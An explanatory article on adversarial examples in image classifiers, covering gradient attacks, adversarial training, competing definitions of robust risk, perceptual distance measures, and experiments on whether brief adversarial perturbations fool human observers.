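# Human-level robustness in machine learning, and failures that are hard to find rather than absent

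## Adversarial examples and why human vision is the standard of comparison

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has found by searching for a mistake in a machine learning system. It is usually a slightly altered version of an input that the system handles correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, a classifier correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Similar attacks work on systems that transcribe speech, detect malware or classify video, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). People still see a panda in the altered picture, which is why researchers compare the robustness of machines with that of human perception.

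### How a search changes a classifier's answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as numbers, and returns a label from a fixed list. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and researchers commonly scale them to run from 0 to 1. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass these values through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to compute a score for each label. The classifier returns the label with the highest score.

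A training program sets the weights, starting from random values and a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. It measures how wrong the scores are with a function called the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

An attacker can apply the same calculus to the picture while keeping the weights fixed. The gradient then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure for a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds a direction in the space of pictures that raises the probability of "cat" and moves the image slightly in that direction. The network then labels the airplane a cat.

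Without a limit on changes, the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the airplane with a photograph of a cat. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm, a rule for assigning a size to a list of changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under a common L-infinity budget of 8/255, every value may move by up to eight steps on the 255-step scale of ordinary image files. The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, and an attacker with that L2 budget could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

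Neither norm matches what real attackers can do, so a system that withstands attacks within these budgets may still fail under more realistic conditions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls such budgets "highly limited" but defends them on the grounds that they are precise enough to test and that a system which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

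Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can still estimate the gradient from repeated queries. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it, and try the resulting images on the real target.

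### The discovery of blind spots

The first adversarial examples targeted spam filters. In 2004, two research groups showed that small changes to a message could get it past the linear classifiers these filters then used. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew wide attention by reporting the same weakness in deep networks that were setting records in image recognition. A group led by Battista Biggio independently found a similar gradient method that year.

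Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. Their method succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a set of photographs that AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, had classified correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The changes were so slight that the before and after pictures look alike. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images and described them in a section titled "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". A blind spot, in this sense, is a set of inputs on which a system fails although its ordinary test results don't reveal the failure.

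Adversarial changes caused far more errors than random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changes found by search, with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, reduced one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors. The failures also carried over to other networks. In one test, two networks were trained on separate halves of the data, and adversarial images were found for the first. When the changes were enlarged to size 0.1, the second network got 43% of the images wrong, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Before the enlargement it got only 5.9% wrong, so the transfer was much weaker when the changes were smaller.

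A network can do well on new test pictures and still have a failure next to almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that this happens because adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets, so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet spread through the space of inputs as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

### Why many small changes add up

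A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable to adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, so exotic pockets aren't needed to explain them.

Take a classifier that computes one weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker move each value by up to 8/255. The best attack raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one (or the reverse, to push the score down). Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

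$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now move each value by the same amount, but toss a coin for the direction. Most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

That is some 55 times less, for a change that is exactly as large at every pixel.

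Failures that are easy to find by search can be almost impossible to find by chance, and the gap in difficulty is far wider than a factor of 55. Suppose a picture's score lies 0.1 from the point where the answer flips. An attacker who knows the weights can flip it by moving each value in the picture one step out of 255, which shifts the score by 0.12. A tester who tries random changes of the full eight steps needs a draw nearly six standard deviations from the average, and should expect to make more than 200 million attempts before seeing one failure. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the general point with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail.

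In the general case, with *n* inputs, weights of average size *m* and an L-infinity budget ε, the best attack shifts the score by ε*mn*. The budget per pixel stays the same as images get larger, and the damage grows in proportion to the number of values. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around a given picture, one gradient computation should be enough to attack it. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

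$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *L* the loss. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, this single step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

The success of such a crude attack is good evidence for the linear account. The shape of the failures also supports it. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved along the gradient direction, they found wrong answers across broad, continuous stretches, which fits badly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. The account also predicts that different networks should make the same mistakes, since each approximates roughly the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6%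 of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the errors. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described theirs as the generally accepted explanation, though it has been challenged.

### Training against the search

Because a single gradient step can produce an adversarial example, it is practical to generate new ones throughout training and teach the network their correct labels. This defence, called adversarial training, cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9% in the 2014 experiments. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped because, as the arithmetic above suggests, most noise has almost no effect on the scores and so gives the network almost nothing to learn from.

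Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They wrote the goal as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the allowed set *S*, that maximizes the loss. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the developer could drive this average to nearly zero, no allowed attack would succeed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack takes many small gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves *S*, moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point.

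They tested the result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. On unaltered pictures, their network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Later models have passed those figures.

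Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly under every allowed change. Researchers can usually measure only the share that survives the attacks they ran, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues tried to close this gap by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The attack reached similar losses each time, which suggested that gradient methods would find nothing much worse, but they conceded that isolated and far more damaging changes might exist. Many other defences did worse under scrutiny, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly refuted most of those in the literature. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers from the field and still described effective defences as very hard to find (quoted in Willison, 2024). NIST counts adversarial training among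 the few approaches that have held up, though it requires more computation and usually loses some accuracy on clean data.

### Why people are the yardstick

Human vision is the standard of comparison because people supply the labels. They decide that a training picture shows a frog, and their answers on the test pictures define what counts as correct. People also decide whether a budget is fair, since researchers check by looking that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their large budget on MNIST by noting that human observers read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues tried a large L2 budget on the same digits and remarked that some of the results might confuse a person as well.

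People also seem not to fail in this way, even on tasks where machines otherwise match them. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, reports that Google's Inception network could sort photographs about as accurately as people or better. Yet Carlini and colleagues describe the gap in adversarial robustness as "astonishingly large". They say an attacker can often reduce a machine that exceeds human accuracy to random guessing, well below the accuracy of the least informed person. They conclude that robustness measures something separate from performance.

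In the early MNIST experiments, an image's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for a network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. People could easily read the adversarial digits, but the networks under attack classified none of them correctly.

People seem robust to adversarial examples, but those who see an image only briefly appear vulnerable to some of them. The white-box search that exposes a network's failures has never been run on a person, because nobody can compute a gradient through the human visual system. The inputs that would fool people may not exist, or no one may have had the means to look for them.

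### Whether a bad input exists, and whether anyone can find it

It can also be unclear whether a machine's failures are absent or just hard to find. OpenAI gives the example of a classifier that reports only its top label and hides the probabilities behind it. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still mislabels every picture it mislabelled before the probabilities were hidden, and an attacker can often find these failures by using a substitute network.

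Hiding the gradient is a poor defence, but cryptography makes sound use of a similar idea. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) distinguishes two standards of robustness. Information-theoretic robustness means that no bad input exists within the allowed set, so no attacker can succeed, however much computing power they have. Computational robustness allows bad inputs to exist and requires only that an attacker with limited resources be unlikely to find one. Much everyday encryption meets only the computational standard, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it. Mądry and colleagues drew the same comparison, and described the aim of a defence as having no adversarial examples, or at least ensuring that "an adversary cannot find them easily".

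Having no bad inputs is a very different requirement from having bad inputs that are hard to find. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) argues that if bad inputs exist but are computationally hard to find, their existence "is not an issue". NIST reports no information-theoretic proofs of security for widely used machine learning algorithms. Developers face computational limits too. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes tasks for which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but learning it is computationally infeasible. Judging a particular system, human or machine, requires asking both whether a bad input exists and whether anyone can find it.

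## Deciding what counts as a failure

Researchers must define a bad input before they can establish whether one exists. The same classifier can pass under one definition in use and fail under another, and even a perfect classifier would fail under some of them. A good definition must be meaningful, which means it picks out failures people care about. It must also be attainable, which means some real system can pass and someone can check that it has.

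### A constant answer or a correct one

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared two versions of robust risk, the probability that an attacker can make a classifier fail on an input drawn at random from the data. Both concern the ball around that input, meaning every input within a distance ρ of it. Write *h* for the classifier, *c* for the true labelling, *D* for the source of the data and $B_\rho(x)$ for the ball around *x*. The constant-in-the-ball risk is

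$$R^C_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists\, z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \neq c(x)\big),$$

and the exact-in-the-ball risk is

$$R^E_\rho(h,c) = \Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists\, z \in B_\rho(x) : h(z) \neq c(z)\big).$$

The constant-in-the-ball risk compares the classifier's answer on the altered picture *z* with the true label of the original picture *x*, while the exact-in-the-ball risk compares it with the true label of *z*. Robust accuracy, the score that researchers usually report, is one minus the constant-in-the-ball risk. As Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, this score measures stability rather than correctness, because it is computed without the true label of the altered picture.

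Sometimes no classifier can give a constant answer within every ball. Suppose a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5 lie a distance of 1.5ρ apart. The image halfway between them is 0.75ρ from each, so it belongs to the ball of radius ρ around each. A classifier with no constant-in-the-ball risk would have to label that image both 3 and 5, which is impossible even for the true labelling. Gourdeau and colleagues give an extreme case in which the data are strings of bits and the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so every input has a neighbour with the opposite label. The true labelling therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible score.

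Keeping the balls small avoids the conflict. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) assume that inputs with different labels lie at least twice the perturbation budget apart, and that the true label never changes inside any ball. (ℓp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity.) If both hold, and a classifier's answers are proven correct and constant around a given share of inputs, its accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least that share. They consider the spacing assumption well supported by data. The assumption about true labels is harder to check because it concerns altered pictures that appear in no dataset.

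The exact-in-the-ball definition avoids the problem because the true labelling always has zero risk when compared with itself, which is why Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it. But checking it requires the true label of every picture in the ball. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings per value, so the ball can contain as many as 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes this kind of risk as typically not measurable. The constant-in-the-ball definition avoids this difficulty by giving all the neighbours the original picture's label.

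Some researchers use no true labels and count a failure whenever the classifier's answer on the perturbed input $z$ differs from its answer on the original input $x$, $h(z)\neq h(x)$. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls this prediction-change risk and contrasts it with the other two definitions. Under this definition, a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around $x$ has no failure there.

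### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A classifier can have no constant-in-the-ball risk and still be wrong inside the ball. This happens when an altered picture has a new true label and the classifier keeps its old answer. Let *H(z)* be the label that people give to *z*, or ⊥ if they can't give one. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered picture *z*, within the budget of a correctly classified picture *x*, for which

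$$h(z)=h(x), \qquad H(z)\neq H(x), \qquad H(z)\neq\bot.$$

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a classifier that gives every input the same label to illustrate the problem. This classifier is perfectly stable but useless. A more realistic classifier first turns each pixel of a digit fully black or white, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. Most small changes then have no effect. But an attacker can draw strokes just below the threshold that make a 1 look like a 4 to people and leave the classifier's black-and-white image unchanged.

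To measure how badly robust classifiers fail in this way, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. Their program searched the dataset for digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then moved the original towards that digit, while limiting the size of the change. One version of the attack limited the L-infinity norm of the change to 0.3 or 0.4. Another kept the number of pixels changed (the L0 norm) small, and its successful attacks altered about 26 pixels on average. The researchers made 100 pictures for each norm, and one researcher also altered 50 digits by hand.

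Tramèr and colleagues had forty people each label 100 pictures of digits, half of them unaltered. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered picture agreed on a new label. They then measured how often classifiers also gave the new label on the successful attacks.

| Automated change | Pictures on which people switched label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
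|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network was built to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When changes within that limit led people to give a picture a new label, the network never switched to that label. There were few pictures, but the ordinary network did better than the adversarially trained one on all three sets, and better than every other robust model tested.

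They also tested a defence proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered pictures at that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered pictures, where people switched label in 88% of cases, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and for many of these pictures the label should have changed. The ordinary test set contains no such pictures, so it can't reveal this failure either.

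Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger budgets made the networks more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but less likely to agree with people when a change to an image made people read it as a different digit. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on these invariance-based examples.

The trade-off arises because distance between pictures doesn't match difference in meaning. For a picture *x*, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. Some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole digit sideways, are larger than ε\*. If the training budget is smaller than ε\*, those changes may still fool the network, but a budget larger than ε\* teaches it to ignore at least one change that matters, so no single budget prevents both mistakes.

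Photographs have the same mismatch. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change with an L2 size of 19, while random noise of that size is imperceptible. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy under such norms "might be neither achievable nor desirable". Their conclusion is convincing for large budgets but less so for the small ones common in work on photographs, where researchers have more reason to think that the label stays fixed.

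### Whether real attackers need small changes

A small ball can also leave out most of the inputs that an attacker would use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes that nobody can see, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with cropping and a large border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

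Researchers often justify studying small changes to inputs with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

They then attacked the best MNIST defence of the time, by Mądry and colleagues, with changes that were easy to see but left the digit readable. Altering the background pixels reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction took a median of only six queries to find an error and required no access to the model's weights.

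An attacker may not need to alter a picture to cause an error. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This works on any classifier with a nonzero error rate, and defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures make it easier. Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier had an error rate of 4.8% after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training, so the expected number of tries falls from about 21 to about 8.

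Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other systems. For example, the fast gradient sign method takes an attacker straight to a single point near each picture. That point is a negligible part of the space, but it is very often an error. He proposed choosing between classifiers according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from an attacker of the specified kind.

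The main argument for small balls is that they provide a minimum test. Mangal and colleagues call robustness within them a "minimal requirement" for safety-critical uses, and *RobustBench* (2020), a standard set of robustness tests, describes it as necessary but not sufficient. If a change that means nothing to a person alters the classifier's answer, the classifier must be relying on something that people don't use. A fixed budget also defines which attacks a defence is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated budget may be useful research but does not break the defence.

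This answers Gilmer and colleagues as long as the norm ball is used only as a test. If an invisible change fools a machine, the machine classifies images differently from people, whether or not an attacker would ever use that change. But passing the test is little evidence of safety. The lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) remind researchers that the norm ball "is not the real game". Training for the test can also produce classifiers that miss changes they should detect, as the MNIST results show.

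### Looking for a better measure of distance

One alternative is to drop the limit on size. In an opinion piece, Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that an altered picture should count as a failure whenever its correct label is unchanged and a previously correct classifier gets it wrong:

$$H(z)=H(x) \quad\text{and}\quad h(z)\neq H(x).$$

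Here *H* stands for the judgement of experts. This covers rotation, blur and recolouring, however large the change in pixels. Attacks that make such changes are called unrestricted. Some repaint a background wall, and others use an image generator to redraw part of the scene.

Designers of these attacks often say that people won't notice the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim by having 346 participants rate whether pictures looked modified. None of the six attacks studied, three that change colours and three that use image generators, produced imperceptible pictures by the paper's standard. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires that people not notice the change, so these pictures don't qualify. They still count under Borji's definition, provided the correct label stays the same.

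Others keep a limit but measure it in a way that is closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from an ideal distance that measures how different two pictures look to people. Nobody can compute that distance efficiently, so they substitute one called LPIPS. It passes both pictures through a neural network, collects the values that the network computes at each layer, rescales them into one long list φ, and takes the L2 distance between the two lists:

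$$d(x,z)=\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(z)\rVert_2.$$

Shifting a picture by one pixel changes most pixel values but can leave the LPIPS distance small. In an online study, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements across several types of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network against changes that are small by this measure and tested it on photographs from 100 classes. They counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five kinds of attack, none of which it had trained on. The network scored 32.5%, against 12.3% for one trained with an L2 budget and 0.5% for one trained with an L-infinity budget.

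So a better distance gives broader robustness, though the network still failed on two pictures in three. But because a neural network computes the distance, an attacker can search for pictures that look very different to people but count as close, or that look alike but count as far apart. Muthukumar and colleagues report that all such distances are open to attack. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes versions that resist attack better because they are built on robust networks, one of them with provable guarantees, and reports that they also match human judgements better. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), however, current measures do not fully reproduce the judgements of particular users on particular tasks.

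Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could classify a new picture by taking one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a less ambitious measure, which uses the training data to find directions that lead from a given picture towards pictures of other classes. It penalises a change only to the extent that the change points in those directions. Heavy noise or blur can then count as mild, while a change of the same L-infinity size that turns the object into something else counts as severe.

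Uncertainty about the right distance measure can make robustness harder to achieve. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) construct a problem in which each input contains three encrypted copies of its label, each locked with a different key. The attacker may replace one copy, and the distance measure determines which one. The keys are so long that the model can store only one. A developer who knows the distance measure during training can make the classifier robust by storing the key to a copy the attacker can't replace. If the attacker can choose the measure after training, they pick the one that lets them replace the copy the model reads. A model that can store all three keys is robust in both cases because it can take a majority vote.

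With more copies, the gap in size becomes very large. In an example from Döttling and colleagues, a model that has to cope with any measure in the class must be at least 250 times as large as one trained for a known measure. They built this problem to make the point, and nothing shows that photographs behave the same way. But developers of image classifiers also lack a known measure, since nobody can write down the distance that matches human vision.

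### Making people the reference

The remaining option is to define failure directly by what people say. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, do this within a norm ball. They count a change δ as adversarial only if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,\quad h(x)=H(x),\quad H(x+\delta)=H(x),\quad h(x+\delta)\neq H(x).$$

The classifier must start out in agreement with people, people must keep their answer, and the classifier must change its own.

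Earlier theoretical work had suggested that no classifier could be both highly accurate and highly robust. Suggala and colleagues attribute this conflict to the constant-in-the-ball definition, which penalises a classifier for changing its answer even when the true label has changed. If people supply the labels, and the only input changes that count are those that leave people's answers the same, then the most accurate possible classifier is also robust or can be made so without losing accuracy. The proof allows any classifier, so it doesn't establish that a computer could learn one that is both accurate and robust.

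Their definition leaves out invariance-based failures, since it excludes every change that alters people's answer. Including them gives a broader human-referenced definition, in which a failure is any input on which the machine's answer departs from what people would say when they see the same input. If *A(x)* is the set of altered pictures an attacker may produce from *x*, the risk is

$$R^H(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists\, z\in A(x): H(z)\neq\bot \ \text{ and } \ h(z)\neq H(z)\big).$$

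This is the exact-in-the-ball risk, except that people's answers replace the true labels and *A(x)* need not be a ball. A model's answer to a meaningless picture doesn't count as a failure. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly uses a "nonrelevant" class for inputs that a person would not assign to any category.

This definition comes closest to what it means for a machine to be as robust as human perception. But if people's answers are correct by definition, people can never fail, and the comparison with machines is decided in advance. Borji avoids this by taking the correct label from experts or physical measurements rather than from the average person. Another solution is to use the settled judgement of a group with plenty of time as the reference and test both individuals and machines against it, so that a person who briefly mistakes a cat for a dog counts as having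 failed.

Using human judges also limits how many pictures can be checked. Fazlija and colleagues recommend 18-minute online sessions at about £9 an hour, or £2.70 per person, with checks that participants can see colours, understand the task and pay attention. Their dataset of 10,000 pictures needed more than 34,000 ratings. That is affordable for checking pictures that an attack has already found. But people can't rate every picture in a ball, so a human study can show that a classifier fails, not that it never does.

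A model could replace some of the judges. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a first screen for modified pictures, and it consistently flagged the pictures produced by four of the six attacks. Mangal and colleagues warn that when one model judges another, an attacker can try to fool both at once.

People also disagree about what a picture shows. If 55 out of 100 people call a digit a 3 and 45 call it a 5, majority rule counts a machine's answer of 5 as wrong. The 70% threshold in the MNIST study would leave that picture unscored. This avoids marking a common human answer as an error, but it also removes the ambiguous pictures near the boundary between classes, where an attacker is likely to look. People rarely disagreed on unaltered digits. Everyone agreed on 98 out of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

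Finally, the answer depends on who is judging and under what conditions. Gilmer and colleagues note that whether someone spots a change depends on how long they have and whether they have a reason to look for one. Fazlija and colleagues exclude colour-blind participants because they would probably miss many colour changes. A result measured against human judgement is therefore incomplete unless it states who the judges were, how long they looked and how much they had to agree for an answer to count.

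| Definition | An altered picture is a failure when | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original | Wrong answers that stay the same | Search for a change, or prove there is none; no labels needed |
| Constant in the ball | the answer differs from the original's true label | Changes of meaning inside the ball, and everything outside it | Search or proof, using the original's label |
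| Exact in the ball | the answer differs from the altered picture's own true label | Everything outside the ball | Needs the true label throughout the ball; in practice, only samples |
| Perceptual distance | the answer differs from the original's true label and a learned distance rates the pictures as similar | Changes that the learned distance misjudges | Search within that distance, then compare the distance with human ratings |
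| Unrestricted | the correct label is unchanged and the classifier gives another | Changes of meaning that the classifier ignores | Search, then human judges |
| Human-referenced | people agree on a label and the classifier gives another | Mistakes that people share, and pictures they disagree about | Search, then human judges under stated viewing conditions |

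## Measuring how easily people are fooled

A white-box attack needs gradients, and researchers can't get gradients from a person, so they use neural networks as substitutes, as black-box attackers do when the target is a machine. They search for a change to a picture that fools one or more networks, then show people the changed picture and ask what they see.

If people keep their original answer, they may be robust, or the networks used to design the attack may not resemble the human visual system closely enough. People also get distracted, press the wrong key and disagree with each other, so experimenters have to compare many answers to attacked pictures with many answers to control pictures.

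### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the first adversarial examples designed to fool people. They attacked ten networks at once, because a change that fools several networks usually fools others too. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack would not rely on detail people can't see.

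Each picture appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern. With so little time, people make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect from altering them can show up as extra errors. The short display also limits the brain's feedback processing, which the neural networks in the study lack.

Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they sorted pictures into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough to be noticeable on a screen. The researchers kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. Two other networks, which were not used in the search, then labelled between 57% and 89% of these pictures as the class the attacker wanted, depending on the network and the pair of classes.

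As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version is exactly as large but no longer lines up with the animal or vegetable, and it almost never fooled the two test networks. It also misled people less. Of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by the same seven researchers and four others, reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The attack raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

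Extra errors could mean only that the attack made the picture harder to see. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues took pictures that belonged to neither of two classes, such as an airplane, altered them towards "cat" or "dog", and made people choose between the two. Since both answers were wrong, people would have chosen each about equally often if the change had only made the picture harder to see. They chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the perturbation pushed people towards a particular answer.

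The effect was much weaker on people than on machines. The attack cut the two test networks' accuracy from at least 96% to 17% or less. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with no time limit, people got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. They conceded that the perturbation may have caused part of the original effect by covering parts of the animal that people needed to see.

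### Guessing what a machine sees

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a machine's wrong answers, using eight experiments with 1,800 people recruited online. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as an object such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between the machine's label and a random alternative, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

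Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and found much less agreement. The 88% is the share of participants whom Zhou and Firestone counted as agreeing with the machine. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures with 48 labels would match the machine about once, so they counted everyone with two or more matches and half of those with exactly one. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would also be counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

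Dujmović and colleagues then varied the alternatives to the machine's label. They showed people ten of the pictures, each with four labels to choose from. With random alternatives, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that shared an obvious feature of the picture, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, one picture contains a bright orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. People had little reason to prefer "volcano" when the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was no better than chance on new images resembling television static. It was slightly below chance on images that fooled several networks, when the alternatives were again well chosen.

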